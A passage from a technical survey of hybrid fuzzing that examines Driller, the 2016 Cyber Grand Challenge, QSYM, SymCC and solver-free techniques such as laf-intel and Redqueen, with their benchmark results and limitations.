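Driller combines AFL, whose logic Stephens and colleagues left unchanged, with angr, a symbolic execution engine for compiled programs:

1. AFL fuzzes the program in an emulator, so Driller doesn't need the source code.
2. If AFL makes a certain number of mutations without triggering a new edge, Driller treats it as stuck. The number is proportional to the length of the input.
3. Driller gives angr the inputs that AFL has kept.
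4. angr traces each input through the program. At every branch, it checks whether the other side would be an edge that AFL has never taken. If so, it queries the solver for an input that goes there, and then continues along the original path.
5. The new inputs join AFL's queue, and AFL resumes.

The cycle continues until the program crashes or time runs out. Driller goes back to fuzzing each time the solver succeeds, whereas the strategy in Böhme and Paul's model switches to targeted tests only once. Driller also sends far fewer queries to the solver than SAGE, which negated every condition on a path. It skips a condition if AFL has already taken both sides of the branch.

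Driller keeps angr on AFL's path by fixing every input byte to its value in AFL's file. Each branch then has only one outcome, so the number of paths can't explode. When angr reaches a branch worth solving, it temporarily lifts these restrictions but keeps the conditions the path itself requires.

Stephens and colleagues illustrate this with a program that reads 100 characters and a 32-bit number. It calls a vulnerable function only if exactly 25 of the characters are "B" and the number is 0x42d614f8. The characters alone give 2^100 paths, too many for a symbolic executor. AFL only needs to find some string with 25 Bs, which it keeps because the string takes a new edge to the check on the number. angr then traces the path for that one string. The path determines which 25 positions hold a B, and the solver finds the number that passes the check.

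Some checks have several parts, and an input that passes only the first would leave AFL stuck again almost immediately. So after angr reaches a new edge, it explores a limited number of further blocks and generates an input for every path it finds there.

Some contest programs send the user a random number and expect it back, so the same input could succeed in one run and fail in the next. Driller therefore keeps the random numbers constant during fuzzing. After finding a crash, it uses symbolic execution to work out which input bytes must repeat the program's output, so that the attack also works with real random numbers.

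### Three solver rounds on one program

The contest program 2b03cf01 receives the design of an electrical circuit and builds a model of its connections. Its first input is a 32-bit mode number, which must be 13980 to build a circuit or 809110 to examine one. AFL reached only 58 basic blocks, mostly initialization code, before it got stuck on this check.

In the first solver round, angr found inputs with both mode numbers. AFL soon stopped at another check, and a second round produced inputs that passed it. AFL then discovered 271 more blocks in the code that analyses the circuit design. When it stalled for the third time, angr found 74 new blocks, which add particular components to the circuit. One function in this code accepts only two models of circuit breaker, numbered 15 and 20. AFL mutated the new inputs until one triggered a bug in the code that handles breakers, about two and a quarter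 hours after the start.

Neither AFL nor symbolic execution crashed this program on its own. AFL never got past the early checks, and the symbolic executor ran into path explosion almost immediately in the input-processing code. The crashing input contains both mode numbers, lowest byte first: 9C 36 00 00 for 13980 and 96 58 0C 00 for 809110.

Stephens and colleagues argue that a fuzzer would also have to search 2^32 values for the breaker models, which is true of blind guessing. But AFL adds numbers up to 35 to existing values, so it could turn a zero into 15 or 20 within a few dozen attempts. AFL still stalled, perhaps because other parts of the component's description also had to be right. The two mode numbers make a more convincing case for the solver.

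### The test on 126 programs

For the main experiment, Stephens and colleagues used 126 of the 131 programs from the contest's 2015 qualifying round, leaving out five that each consisted of several communicating programs. They tested each program with AFL alone, with symbolic execution alone and with Driller, and stopped at the first crash or after 24 hours. The symbolic executor used recent techniques for merging similar paths, so it was a fair baseline.

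Symbolic execution crashed 16 programs, AFL 68 and Driller 77. AFL had also crashed 13 of the 16, so the two separate methods together account for 71, and Driller crashed six that neither did. It missed none that they had crashed. The 126 programs divide up as follows:

| What happened with Driller | Programs |
|---|---|
| AFL crashed the program without the solver | 68 |
| AFL crashed it after help from the solver | 9 |
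| The solver produced new inputs, but no crash followed | 4 |
| AFL got stuck and the solver produced nothing new | 28 |
| AFL kept finding new inputs but no crash | 17 |

AFL thus got stuck on 41 programs, and the solver could help with only 13. Some of the other 28 may have had no reachable code left to discover. On others, angr may have reached its limits of one hour and four gigabytes of memory per trace. The developers of QSYM, a later hybrid, considered such engines too slow and compared their own with Driller's on the same programs.

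Where the solver did succeed, a few inputs went a long way. It generated 101 inputs for the 13 programs, or about eight each, and nine of the 13 then crashed. Stephens and colleagues also recorded how Driller first reached each edge:

| Source of the edges | Programs where Driller called the solver | The 13 programs where the solver succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing before the first solver call | 84.2% | 28.4% |
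| Solver | 3.3% | 15.1% |
| Fuzzing afterwards | 12.5% | 56.5% |

In both columns, fuzzing after the solver ran found nearly four edges for every one the solver found itself. AFL reached those later edges by mutating inputs the solver had supplied, so the solver's direct share of coverage understates its value.

In the 84.2% figure, the first fuzzing run gets credit for all the coverage on programs where the solver produced nothing, even if that coverage was low. The figure is also hard to reproduce. A simple average over the 41 programs would be about 77%, so Stephens and colleagues must have weighted the programs differently or included some that never called the solver. The column heading in their paper reads "across all binaries", but the caption restricts the column to programs that called the solver.

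### How fair was the comparison?

AFL and Driller each had four processor cores per program for fuzzing. Driller could also use 64 cores, shared among all the programs, for its solver. Part of its advantage over AFL could therefore come from extra computing power.

The effect was probably small. The pool provides about 1.6 extra cores for each of the 41 programs on which AFL got stuck, if they are spread evenly. At 1,000 runs a second per core, four cores complete about 346 million runs in 24 hours, so blind guessing has an 8% chance of hitting a particular 32-bit number. With 1.6 more cores the chance is 11%, and a program like 2b03cf01 requires several such hits. Extra cores might have been enough for an easier check, though, and the experiment doesn't rule this out for any of the nine additional crashes. Stephens and colleagues also report a single count for each method, without repeated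 runs to show how much AFL's results vary by chance.

A larger concern is how far the result applies to other software. DARPA commissioned the programs for the contest to challenge automated analysis. They ran on DECREE, an operating system with seven system calls, compared with more than 300 in Linux (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018, *Mechanical Phish*). This spared the teams most of the modelling work that KLEE's developers had to do. Most of the programs were also small compared with a browser or a word processor. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, who include most of Driller's developers, expected the contest systems to struggle with real-world software, much as the first self-driving cars, built for a desert race, would have struggled in a city.

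How much the solver has to do also depends on how many hard branches the programs contain, which was up to the people who wrote them. The solver would have less to do if the collection had fewer fixed numbers or the fuzzer started with good seeds, such as a recording of one valid session with 2b03cf01.

Stephens and colleagues report that Driller crashed 77 programs in 24 hours, as many as the best team in the qualifying round. They call this comparison only indicative, because they had more time to prepare and could refine Driller during its development. The early version they entered in the qualifying round, after two and a half weeks of work, crashed 42. The figure of 77 is therefore open to Zalewski's objection to retrospective comparisons. The comparison between AFL and Driller is less open to it, because the same team ran both on the same programs.

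### Where the cycle fails

Because Driller relies on AFL's coverage map, it can miss branches that need solving. Suppose a program uses the same function to compare the user's command with each of three names. Once AFL or angr has covered the function's edges for the first name, Driller doesn't solve for them again, even though the second and third names lead to different code. The limited exploration after each new edge only partly fixes this.

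Checksums can cause a harder problem. Suppose a program reads a command and its hash, a number calculated from the command, and rejects the input if the two don't match. The solver can calculate the right hash for a given command, which gets AFL past the check. But almost any mutation of the command or the hash makes them disagree again, so AFL can't explore the code that depends on the command. If that code contains further checks, the solver has to solve each one, and Driller becomes a slow symbolic executor with the usual path explosion. AFL can still mutate parts of the input that the hash doesn't cover. Removing checksums for fuzzing, as LLVM advises, avoids the problem but requires the source code.

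### The 2016 final

More than 100 teams entered the Cyber Grand Challenge, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. They competed for nearly $4 million in prizes, according to DARPA (2016). Each team's system had 64 servers with 1,280 processor cores in total, and nobody could intervene once the contest began. The systems received 82 sets of previously unseen programs over 95 rounds of at least five minutes each.

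A crash was no longer enough. A system had to show that it could control the program's execution or read four bytes of secret data. It also had to defend its own copies of the programs. Team Shellphish (2017), in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, explain that a team's score for each program in each round was the product of three numbers:

- **Availability**, from 0 to 100, which fell if a patch slowed the program down or broke it.
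- **Security**, which was 2 if no rival exploited the program in that round and 1 otherwise.
- **Evaluation**, from 1 to 2, depending on how many of the six rivals the team successfully attacked.

A working program that nobody exploited therefore earned 200 points, even if the team attacked no one. Attacking two rivals raised this to about 267. Installing a patch reduced a program's availability to zero for one round, so the team earned nothing for it in that round.

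| System | Team | Points | Program sets exploited | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | 11 | 187 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 | 4 | 214 |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 | 15 | 402 |

The three finished in almost the reverse order of their success in attacking. Mechanical Phish, which used Driller, exploited more program sets than any other system. But it patched nearly every program, and Team Shellphish estimate that the resulting interruptions lost it about 17,000 points. They calculate that it would have won if it had patched each program only after finding an exploit for it. Mayhem won despite being offline for most of the second half. Team Shellphish also calculate that a team that did nothing would have scored 255,678 points and taken third place.

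The final ranking is therefore poor evidence about methods for finding bugs. Even the number of exploited programs depends on more than finding bugs. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in over 40 programs but produced only 15 exploits, partly because of faults in its own software.

### What each method did in the winning systems

All three systems included symbolic execution. Mayhem combined a symbolic executor with a fuzzer called Murphy, while Xandra used a software-hardening tool that included symbolic execution (TechBeacon's *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge recap*). Mayhem's symbolic executor came from the Carnegie Mellon project that Zalewski had criticized a year earlier. *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (Brooks, 2017) describes this executor as a mixture of KLEE's approach and concolic execution.

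Team Shellphish write that every competitor also used AFL. This is one team's statement about its rivals, but it suggests that AFL had become standard less than two years after it became widely known. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that almost every competitor used symbolic execution. The contest was therefore closer to a comparison of hybrids than to a comparison of fuzzing with symbolic execution.

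According to its builders, Mechanical Phish used AFL as the core of its bug finder and symbolic execution for the specific checks that AFL could not pass. The best available measure of how the work was divided between them comes from the earlier experiment, in which 68 of Driller's 77 crashes (88%) needed no solver. Lists of components aren't enough to calculate a similar figure for Mayhem or Xandra.

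Mechanical Phish also used symbolic execution to turn crashes into working attacks. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues give the example of a function that copies a name into a 20-byte buffer without checking its length. AFL can easily find a name long enough to cause a crash. Tracing that input with angr shows that bytes 21 to 24 overwrite the function's return address. To produce the exploit, angr adds two conditions to the formula before passing it to the solver: the first 20 bytes must contain the attacker's code, and the next four must contain the address of that code.

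The team paired this tool with a much faster one that changed a crashing input one byte at a time and recorded which bytes affected the processor's registers. The faster tool failed if the program had transformed the bytes, for example by multiplying them. Another component traced inputs symbolically to detect secret data in the program's output. It served as an oracle for leaks that don't cause a crash, but it was too slow to run on every input, so it ran only on those that AFL marked as interesting.

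After the final, Mayhem entered the contest for human hackers at the DEF CON conference and finished last of 15 teams, according to Communications of the ACM. DARPA, which later organized a similar contest for AI systems, had regarded the machines as only a first step. Mechanical Phish assisted Shellphish's human team in the same event. It recorded how people used each program and took their inputs as seeds. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that the system produced more than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found, and could not have found some of them without the human inputs. Because people understood a program's purpose, their inputs had taken the fuzzer into compartments the solver had not reached.

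## QSYM and SymCC: rebuilding the solver side to serve the fuzzer

Driller's solver could help with only 13 of the 41 contest programs on which AFL got stuck, and most of the contest's programs were small. Yun, Lee and colleagues (2018) argued that slow concolic executors kept hybrid fuzzers from being used on ordinary software, and built QSYM, a faster executor for hybrid fuzzing. When they tried Driller on 11 widely used programs and libraries, such as libpng and ffmpeg, it failed on five because it handled some system calls wrongly or not at all. In half an hour, Driller produced fewer than ten tests on average, while QSYM produced hundreds.

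### The cost of emulation

Researchers generally attributed the slowness of symbolic execution to path explosion and constraint solving. To measure the overhead that remains without them, Yun and colleagues ran small checksum programs in KLEE and in angr, the engine Driller uses, with no forking and no solver queries. The programs ran about 3,000 times slower in KLEE than directly on the processor, and more than 321,000 times slower in angr.

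These two figures come from different programs, because angr did not support a system call that the Coreutils programs need. Both engines did run one small program that normally takes about a millisecond. KLEE took 0.285 seconds and angr took 462 seconds, so KLEE slowed the program by a factor of only a few hundred. Angr is probably slower partly because its symbolic executor is written in Python.

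Without its main optimizations, KLEE spent 92% of its running time in the solver. But KLEE explores many paths through small programs and queries the solver at every branch that depends on the input. A hybrid fuzzer's executor follows one long path at a time, and most instructions on that path don't affect the branch it needs to solve. On the contest programs, Driller spent 70% of its time on emulation, 27% on saving snapshots of the program's state, and about 3% on the solver and everything else.

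Emulation is slow largely because KLEE and angr first translate the program into a simpler intermediate language. Intel's 64-bit processors have 1,795 instructions, while KLEE's intermediate language has 62, so engineers have far fewer cases to program. But the engine has more instructions to execute, because angr's translation turns each machine instruction in the contest programs into 4.69 simpler ones on average. Translation also takes time, so engines translate and store whole basic blocks. They emulate the entire block if any part of it depends on the input. In four real programs, only 30% of the instructions in such blocks needed symbolic execution.

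### A faster executor

QSYM runs the program's own machine code instead of translating it into an intermediate language. It uses Intel Pin, a tool that inserts extra code into a program while it runs. The inserted code builds a formula for each instruction that handles input data, and the processor executes all other instructions as usual.

The C function `memset`, which fills a region of memory with one value, shows the difference. Its first basic block has seven instructions. If only the length of the region comes from the input, QSYM executes only the last two, a comparison and a jump, symbolically. An engine that works on whole basic blocks must also emulate the instructions that copy the value across a wide register, which are hard to express as formulas. On the contest programs, QSYM executed about a fifth as many instructions symbolically as Driller, even after Yun and colleagues adjusted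 the count for angr's translation.

QSYM also sends the solver only the conditions that share input bytes with the target branch. KLEE and SAGE already did this, but Driller did not. One contest program lets users create accounts, log in and send messages. To reach the code that deletes a message, QSYM changed only one menu command in the seed. Driller reached the same code, but it first solved conditions on the user names that the fuzzer had already explored, and its input replaced those names with arbitrary bytes.

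Yun and colleagues then removed the snapshots. Snapshots save time when one engine explores both sides of a branch, as KLEE does, but a fuzzer's inputs take different paths, so a snapshot from one is rarely useful for another. Snapshots did help Driller, whose coverage was better with them on 76 contest programs and worse on 17. QSYM executes programs fast enough that rerunning them takes less time than managing snapshots.

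Because QSYM doesn't take snapshots, it can use the real operating system. An engine that restores an earlier state of the program would also have to restore the system's records of open files and memory, so its developers usually write models of the system calls instead. Linux had 337 system calls at the time, and angr modelled 22. Its model of `mmap`, which programs use to load a file into memory, returned empty memory instead of the file's contents. QSYM makes the real call with the values from the current run, so it explores only one outcome of each call, while KLEE's models let it explore more than one.

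QSYM's formulas may lack conditions that a system call imposes. In an example from conference slides by Yun and colleagues, a program reads two numbers, x and y, passes x to a system call, and then reaches a bug if y² equals 1337². The formulas omit what the call requires of x, but the check before the bug depends only on y. QSYM therefore keeps the old value of x, which already got the program to that check, and solves for y = 1337.

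### Optimistic solving

Some conditions concern the same byte and seem to contradict each other. The program `file`, which identifies file types, contains two such tests:

```c
if (ch >= 0x20 && ch < 0x7f)   // printable ASCII?
    ...
if (ch == 0x7f)                // possible ELF program file?
    ...
```

If the character `ch` in the fuzzer's input is "A" (0x41), the run passes the ASCII test and fails the ELF test. To reverse the ELF test while staying on the same path, the solver must find a value that is at least 0x20, below 0x7f and equal to 0x7f. No such value exists, so a conventional concolic executor produces no input for that branch.

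The program can still reach the ELF test when the character isn't printable, though the run the engine followed doesn't show this. When the full formula has no solution, QSYM solves only the last condition. It then writes 0x7f into the file and passes the file to the fuzzer. If the program reaches the ELF test by another route, as `file` does, the new input passes the test. If the test were inside the ASCII branch, the guess would be wrong, and the fuzzer would discard the file after one run showed no new coverage.

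QSYM's other shortcuts also depend on the fuzzer to check the solver's answers by running them, which is why the solver can be wrong. At 1,000 runs a second, the fuzzer can reject 100 wrong answers in a tenth of a second, while a conventional executor can spend minutes on a complete formula and still fail to solve it. SAGE had already tolerated many wrong predictions, but QSYM's developers deliberately made formulas incomplete to save time.

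A symbolic executor that drops conditions can no longer show that a path is impossible, so it cannot support a proof like the one for the Windows cursor code. Yun and colleagues warn that without an efficient way to check the answers, optimistic solving would mostly produce false positives. They suggest it could also work for generating exploits, since running an exploit shows whether it works.

For optimistic solving, QSYM uses only the last condition on a path because it is usually simple and directly controls the target branch. In the paper's tests, keeping more conditions mostly slowed solving without finding more bugs.

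### Skipping repetitive code

Before `file` reaches its ELF test, it may try to decompress the input. Decompression repeats the same few blocks many times, and each round makes the formulas more complicated, until the solver is unlikely to solve them. Yet the tests that follow may not depend on the result of decompression.

QSYM therefore counts how often each block runs and generates new conditions only when the count is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). To avoid skipping too many executions, it can count several as one. With groups of eight, it would treat fewer than 70 of a block's first 1,000 executions symbolically, and fewer than 150 of the first million. It also keeps a separate count for each chain of function calls that leads to the block. Otherwise, repeated comparisons of one string could cause QSYM to skip a different comparison elsewhere in the program.

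Yun and colleagues tested pruning on 19 seed files for four real programs, with a limit of five minutes per file. Pruning cut the total time from 94.2 minutes to 63.6 and raised the newly found coverage from 11.8% to 13.2%. The limits added up to 95 minutes, so nearly every run without pruning must have timed out.

### Contest programs and planted bugs

To compare the executors directly, Yun and colleagues ran QSYM and Driller without a fuzzer for five minutes each on the 126 contest programs from Driller's evaluation. QSYM achieved better coverage on 104, Driller on 18, and they tied on the rest. When Driller had 30 minutes and QSYM still had five, QSYM was ahead on 98. Driller did better on programs with many nested branches near the start, where it could reuse one snapshot for several new inputs.

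The result is strong evidence that QSYM is the faster executor, but it doesn't show much about how many more bugs a hybrid would find. Each run started from an input that triggers the program's known bug, so the seed had already passed the checks that had stopped AFL. The score also ignores the size of each win, so an engine wins a program by finding one more edge than its rival, even if both have found thousands.

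The largest margin came from LAVA-M, a benchmark with 2,265 bugs that its creators planted automatically in four Linux utilities. In five hours, QSYM found 1,368 of them. VUzzer, a fuzzer that analyses a program to choose better mutations, had found 95. The counts for each program add up to one less in both cases:

| Program | Planted bugs | QSYM | VUzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `uniq` | 28 | 28 | 27 |
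| `base64` | 44 | 44 | 17 |
| `md5sum` | 57 | 57 | 0 |
| `who` | 2,136 | 1,238 | 50 |

QSYM found 14 times as many bugs as VUzzer, but `who` accounts for most of the difference. On the other three programs together, QSYM found about three times as many bugs as VUzzer, 129 to 44. Yun and colleagues took VUzzer's figures from its own paper because VUzzer did worse on their slower machine.

The benchmark also suits solvers. A planted bug typically triggers when four bytes of the input equal a particular number, so it sits behind a hard branch like line 6 of `check`. Real bugs don't usually have this kind of guard. LAVA-M is therefore a good test of whether a tool can solve hard comparisons, but a poor guide to how many bugs the tool would find in ordinary software.

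It does show the value of optimistic solving, since QSYM found more bugs with it than without it in all four programs. `base64`, for example, uses each input character to look up a value in a table. To follow the lookup, QSYM fixes the character to its current value, so any later condition that requires a different character has no solution. With optimistic solving, QSYM ignores that restriction and tries the required character.

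### Thirteen new bugs

QSYM and AFL together also found 13 previously unknown bugs in eight real programs, in three-hour runs on one workstation. Others had already fuzzed all eight. Yun and colleagues list OSS-Fuzz as the earlier fuzzer for four of the programs, which contained five of the bugs, and AFL for the other four, which contained the other eight bugs.

One bug in `file` was in code that reads one section of ELF files. The programmer had meant to check that a size was between 4 and 20, but wrote "or" instead of "and", so every size passed. None of the seeds was an ELF file, but QSYM built a valid one, including the required section and the name "GNU". Reaching a bug in ffmpeg required satisfying a condition with about ten parts. QSYM satisfied it by changing seven bytes, and AFL then reached the bug by mutating the new file.

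OSS-Fuzz had missed all of these bugs despite running ten trillion tests a day, but this does not establish Yun and colleagues' conclusion that they all require precisely constructed inputs. Those tests were spread across all of OSS-Fuzz's projects, and the researchers do not report whether the OSS-Fuzz harnesses reached the faulty code. They also acknowledge that ordinary fuzzing could find the tcpdump bug, although it took three hours longer. Someone else had independently found the bug in `file` with a static analysis tool. The ffmpeg case is more convincing because the condition explains why mutation failed.

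### What a solver adds to good seeds

Yun and colleagues compared the hybrid with the plain fuzzer on the image library libpng, giving each three cores. The hybrid used two copies of AFL and one of QSYM, and the plain fuzzer used three copies of AFL. They ran both for six hours with different shares of a collection of 141 PNG images as seeds.

In the runs without any images, AFL and the hybrid both started from a file of 256 "A"s. AFL made little progress because libpng rejects a file without the right header. The hybrid solved the header check and explored more than 20% of the library's code paths, slightly more than AFL did when it started with 28 images, a fifth of the full set.

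With all 141 images, the hybrid still reached more code, but the gain was smaller. None of the images contained a `hIST` section, which lists how often each colour occurs. This section must come after the colour table and before the image data, and QSYM generated suitable files by solving the conditions in the code. For a common format, collecting sample files may be easier than setting up a solver. The solver is more useful for private formats and for features that samples rarely include.

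### Compiling symbolic execution into the program

To make QSYM fast, its developers had to describe the meaning of individual Intel instructions, so the tool works on only one family of processors. They also left out floating-point arithmetic. *Symbolic execution with SymCC* (Poeplau and Francillon, 2020) describes a way to keep the speed while returning to a simple intermediate language.

Francillon and Poeplau had already compared four engines in 2019. Execution was fastest with machine code, but formulas generated from source code were easier to solve. For the C expression `data[3] == 55`, KLEE's query compares one byte with 55. S2E, which starts from machine code, extends the byte to 64 bits, combines it with part of a memory address, adds a constant and then removes the extra bits. In *Symbolic execution by compiling symbolic handling into binaries with SymCC and SymQEMU* (2022), they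 caution that only 24 of the 131 contest programs worked in all four engines.

SymCC replaces the normal compiler for C and C++. An interpreter such as KLEE decodes each instruction every time it runs, works out the matching formula, and moves on. SymCC does the decoding once, when it compiles the program, and inserts calls that build the formulas. Poeplau and Francillon give the example of a function that checks whether one number is twice another. In simplified C, the compiled version amounts to this:

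```c
int is_double(int a, int b) {
    Expr ea = parameter_expression(0);
    Expr eb = parameter_expression(1);
    Expr doubled = shift_left(eb, constant(1));
    set_return_expression(equal(doubled, ea));

    return a == (b << 1);   // the original function
}
```

The last line performs the original computation, and the lines above it perform the same computation on formulas. In `check`, the compiled program would build the condition α = 0xdeadbeef when it reaches line 6, then call the solver to find an input that takes the other branch. The analysis runs inside the program, without an interpreter or an external monitor.

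Most data in a program doesn't depend on the input, so SymCC also inserts checks that skip the symbolic work for such data. One contest program fills a region of memory with pseudo-random numbers before it reads any input, which normally takes 8 milliseconds. With SymCC, this took 27 seconds without the checks and 0.14 seconds with them.

SymCC's compiler extension and support library each have about 1,000 lines of code, compared with 16,000 for QSYM. However, SymCC can reuse the part of QSYM that simplifies formulas and queries the solver, and Poeplau and Francillon did so in their experiments, which gave SymCC optimistic solving as well. When they gave a small login program the name "john", SymCC proposed "root" as the next input and labelled the file "optimistic".

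### How much faster is SymCC?

On the contest programs, SymCC was on average 10 times faster than QSYM and 12 times faster than KLEE, which could run only 56 of the 116 programs. With no symbolic input, it was 28 and 30 times faster.

Much of this gain comes from faster start-up. QSYM and KLEE took about nine seconds to start, even for a trivial program, while SymCC took 0.13 seconds. After Poeplau and Francillon subtracted the start-up times, SymCC was only 2.7 times faster than QSYM and 2.4 times faster than KLEE. The larger figures are still relevant to hybrid fuzzing, because the engine analyses many short runs and restarts for each one. But programs took 58% longer to compile with SymCC and were 3.4 times larger.

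SymCC's greater speed did not improve its tests. From the same inputs, it achieved better coverage than QSYM on 47 programs and worse on 40, which is expected because the two tools share a solver component.

Poeplau and Francillon then combined each engine with two copies of AFL and ran the hybrids on three real programs for 24 hours, 30 times each. The average times per analysis, in seconds, were:

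| Program | SymCC: execution | SymCC: solver | QSYM: execution | QSYM: solver | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenJPEG | 1.9 | 26.4 | 14.9 | 15.7 | 1.1 |
| libarchive | 1.6 | 0.2 | 19.1 | 1.8 | 11.6 |
| tcpdump | 0.3 | 0.3 | 27.1 | 8.2 | 58.8 |

On OpenJPEG, an image library, SymCC cut execution time by almost 90% but was hardly faster overall, because the solver now took 93% of the total time. For this program, execution was no longer the bottleneck that Yun and colleagues had diagnosed.

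The hybrid with SymCC reached significantly more code on all three programs, with larger gains where the speed-up was larger. It also found two serious memory errors in OpenJPEG, which OSS-Fuzz routinely tests, while the hybrid with QSYM found no new vulnerabilities. On an older version of OpenJPEG with known bugs, the number of crashes did not differ significantly. For libarchive and tcpdump, Poeplau and Francillon used a single file containing the letter "A" as the seed, which leaves more for a solver to do than a collection of real files would.

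Even SymCC is far slower than a fuzzer. AFL's documentation recommends programs that complete at least 500 runs a second. At that speed, AFL completes about 300 runs in the time SymCC takes to analyse one tcpdump input, and about 14,000 in the time it takes to analyse one OpenJPEG input. With QSYM, the tcpdump figure was almost 18,000. One analysis can produce many new inputs, so these ratios aren't the time per test in Böhme and Paul's model, but they show how strongly engineering affects it.

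### What came after SymCC

SymCC needs source code. In 2021, Poeplau and Francillon introduced SymQEMU, which inserts the same kind of calls while the emulator QEMU translates a compiled program. It performed about as well as SymCC on the same three programs. When each configuration had three cores, the hybrid with SymQEMU also significantly outperformed AFL alone. The SymCC experiments had not included this comparison.

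Chen, Han and colleagues report in *SYMSAN* that the next bottleneck was keeping track of formulas in memory, which took up at least 65% of SymCC's time on the program `objdump`. Their tool, SymSan, stores formulas in one large table and refers to each by a 32-bit number. It calculates where to find the number for a given memory address, while SymCC searches for it. SymSan never frees entries during a run, since most runs last less than a second. *SYMSAN* reports that the tool was 62 times faster than earlier engines and used 6.5 times less memory.

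A faster symbolic execution engine doesn't necessarily make a much better hybrid, because the fuzzer does most of the exploring and the solver may take most of the remaining time. *Fuzzing-based Mutation Testing of C/C++ Software in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses SymCC for its hybrid and describes it as performing similarly to SymSan and SymQEMU. SymSan was also unsuitable for some of the paper's programs because it works only with 64-bit code.

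The newest engines address other limits. SymCC treats results from code it did not compile as fixed values. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes a system for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, SymCC models only 30 functions of the standard C library and omits common ones such as `strcmp`, which compares two strings. The solver can therefore miss the hard branches that a hybrid fuzzer needs it to solve. The ATLANTIS team added support for such functions and separated the executor from the solver so that engines for different programming languages could share one solver.

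*Cottontail* (2025) adds a language model to SymCC to generate highly structured inputs. On parsers such as the XML library Expat and the database SQLite, SymCC's own coverage levelled off within an hour.

*Compiling WebAssembly Concolic Execution with Staging, Continuations, and Snapshots (Extended Version)* (2026) also brings back snapshots, in a compiled engine for WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in web browsers. Unlike QSYM and SymCC, the engine has enough control over the program's execution to resume it from a saved point. Its developers agree with Yun and colleagues that snapshots help little in a hybrid fuzzer, because the engine doesn't know at which branch a mutated input leaves the earlier path.

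SymCC is still available, but its README describes the project as "currently understaffed". Eurecom's *SymCC* page says that the French research institute maintains the tool only as staff time allows.

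## Passing hard branches without a solver, and independent comparisons of hybrids

SymCC is short of maintainers, and every symbolic executor needs constant work to keep up with new compilers, libraries and processors. But many of the hard branches in real programs only compare a few bytes of the input with a fixed value. Fuzzer developers have found several ways to pass such branches without a solver, so part of a hybrid's advantage may not depend on its solver.

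### Splitting the comparison

A fuzzer gets stuck on line 6 of `check` because a partly correct value produces no new coverage. A compiler can change this by splitting the comparison into four:

```c
if ((x >> 24) == 0xde)
    if (((x >> 16) & 0xff) == 0xad)
        if (((x >> 8) & 0xff) == 0xbe)
            if ((x & 0xff) == 0xef)
                buf[8] = 1;
```

The function behaves as before, but each correct byte now leads to a new edge, so a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the input and works on the next byte. If the fuzzer knows which byte to change, it needs an average of 256 random guesses per byte, or 1,024 in total instead of 4.3 billion. At 1,000 runs a second, that takes about one second instead of 50 days. If the four bytes are somewhere in a 1,000-byte file and the fuzzer changes one random byte at a time, it needs about a million runs, or 17 minutes.

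The compiler extension laf-intel splits comparisons automatically. Its developers announced it to AFL's users in August 2016, in the mailing-list thread *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations*, and AFL++ now includes it. According to AFL++'s page on *laf-intel instrumentation*, the extension turns "greater than or equal" into separate tests for "greater than" and "equal", and tests the sign of signed numbers separately. It then splits all 16-, 32- and 64-bit comparisons into single-byte tests. Other options rewrite switch statements and calls to string functions such as `strcmp`.

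Eight days after the announcement, Konstantin Serebryany wrote in the same thread that it had inspired him to add libFuzzer's value profile mode, which counts matching bits. He later tried it on woff2, a library for web fonts, without seeds. Ordinary libFuzzer was stuck at a coverage count of 24 after two million runs, while with value profile it reached 173 after 1.1 million. Speed fell from about 190,000 runs a second to 5,400, probably in part because inputs that get further into the program take longer to process.

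The benefit was less clear on image decoders, where Serebryany and Zalewski got different results and each called his own benchmarks "crappy". Serebryany reported that value profile raised edge coverage of libpng by more than 50% overnight. Zalewski added comparison tracing to AFL and saw no difference on a JPEG and a PNG decoder in the first several hours. Tracing slowed the programs by about 15%, and he suspected that this cancelled out the gain. AFL did slightly better with tracing in some sessions that started from a non-image file.

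### Copying the expected value

*REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) describes a fuzzer that can find all four bytes at once. Programs often compare parts of the input before changing them much, so one side of a comparison often appears in the input too. When it does, the fuzzer can replace it there with the value from the other side.

Suppose that a harness passes the first four bytes of a file to `check`, and that the file consists of twelve "A"s. Redqueen then works as follows:

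1. It runs the program and records both sides of every comparison. At line 6, these are 0x41414141, which is "AAAA" as a number, and 0xdeadbeef.
2. "AAAA" occurs at nine positions in the file, so Redqueen replaces as many bytes as possible with random ones without changing the program's path. The file might become "kT9vRw2mXa7e". When Redqueen runs the program again, line 6 compares 0xdeadbeef with "kT9v", which occurs only at the start.
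3. It prepares replacements for those four bytes. Because it doesn't know whether the program tests for equality or for order, it also tries the values one higher and one lower. It tries several encodings too, such as reversed byte order and decimal digits.
4. It runs the program with each replacement. The bytes EF BE AD DE, which an ordinary PC reads as 0xdeadbeef, pass the check.

Randomizing the file matters most when it contains long stretches of the same byte. The smallest valid disk image for ext4, a Linux file system, is 64 kilobytes, mostly zeros. Without randomization, a comparison with a single zero would give Redqueen more than 60,000 positions to try. Finding which bytes it can safely randomize usually takes a few hundred runs. Redqueen does this only once for each input it keeps, so the millions of ordinary fuzzing runs are no slower.

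Redqueen needs no source code, no model of the operating system, and no description of what most instructions do. When a program calls a function with two memory addresses, Redqueen records the first 128 bytes at each, in case the function compares strings. This crude rule helped with `ar`, a program that bundles compiled files and checks their first characters with `strncmp`. At the time, laf-intel could split `strcmp` but not `strncmp`, and it did worse on `ar` than Redqueen. AFL++'s version of laf-intel now covers both functions. AFL++ also adopted Redqueen's method under the name CmpLog.

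### Repairing checksums

Redqueen can also deal with checksums. The program being tested calculates the correct checksum in every run and compares it with the one in the file, so Redqueen can read the correct value from that comparison.

Aschermann and colleagues show this with two nested checksums in an 18-byte file. The first eight bytes must hold the sum of all later bytes, and the next eight must hold the sum of the last two. If both sums are right and the file ends in "RQ", the program reaches a bug.

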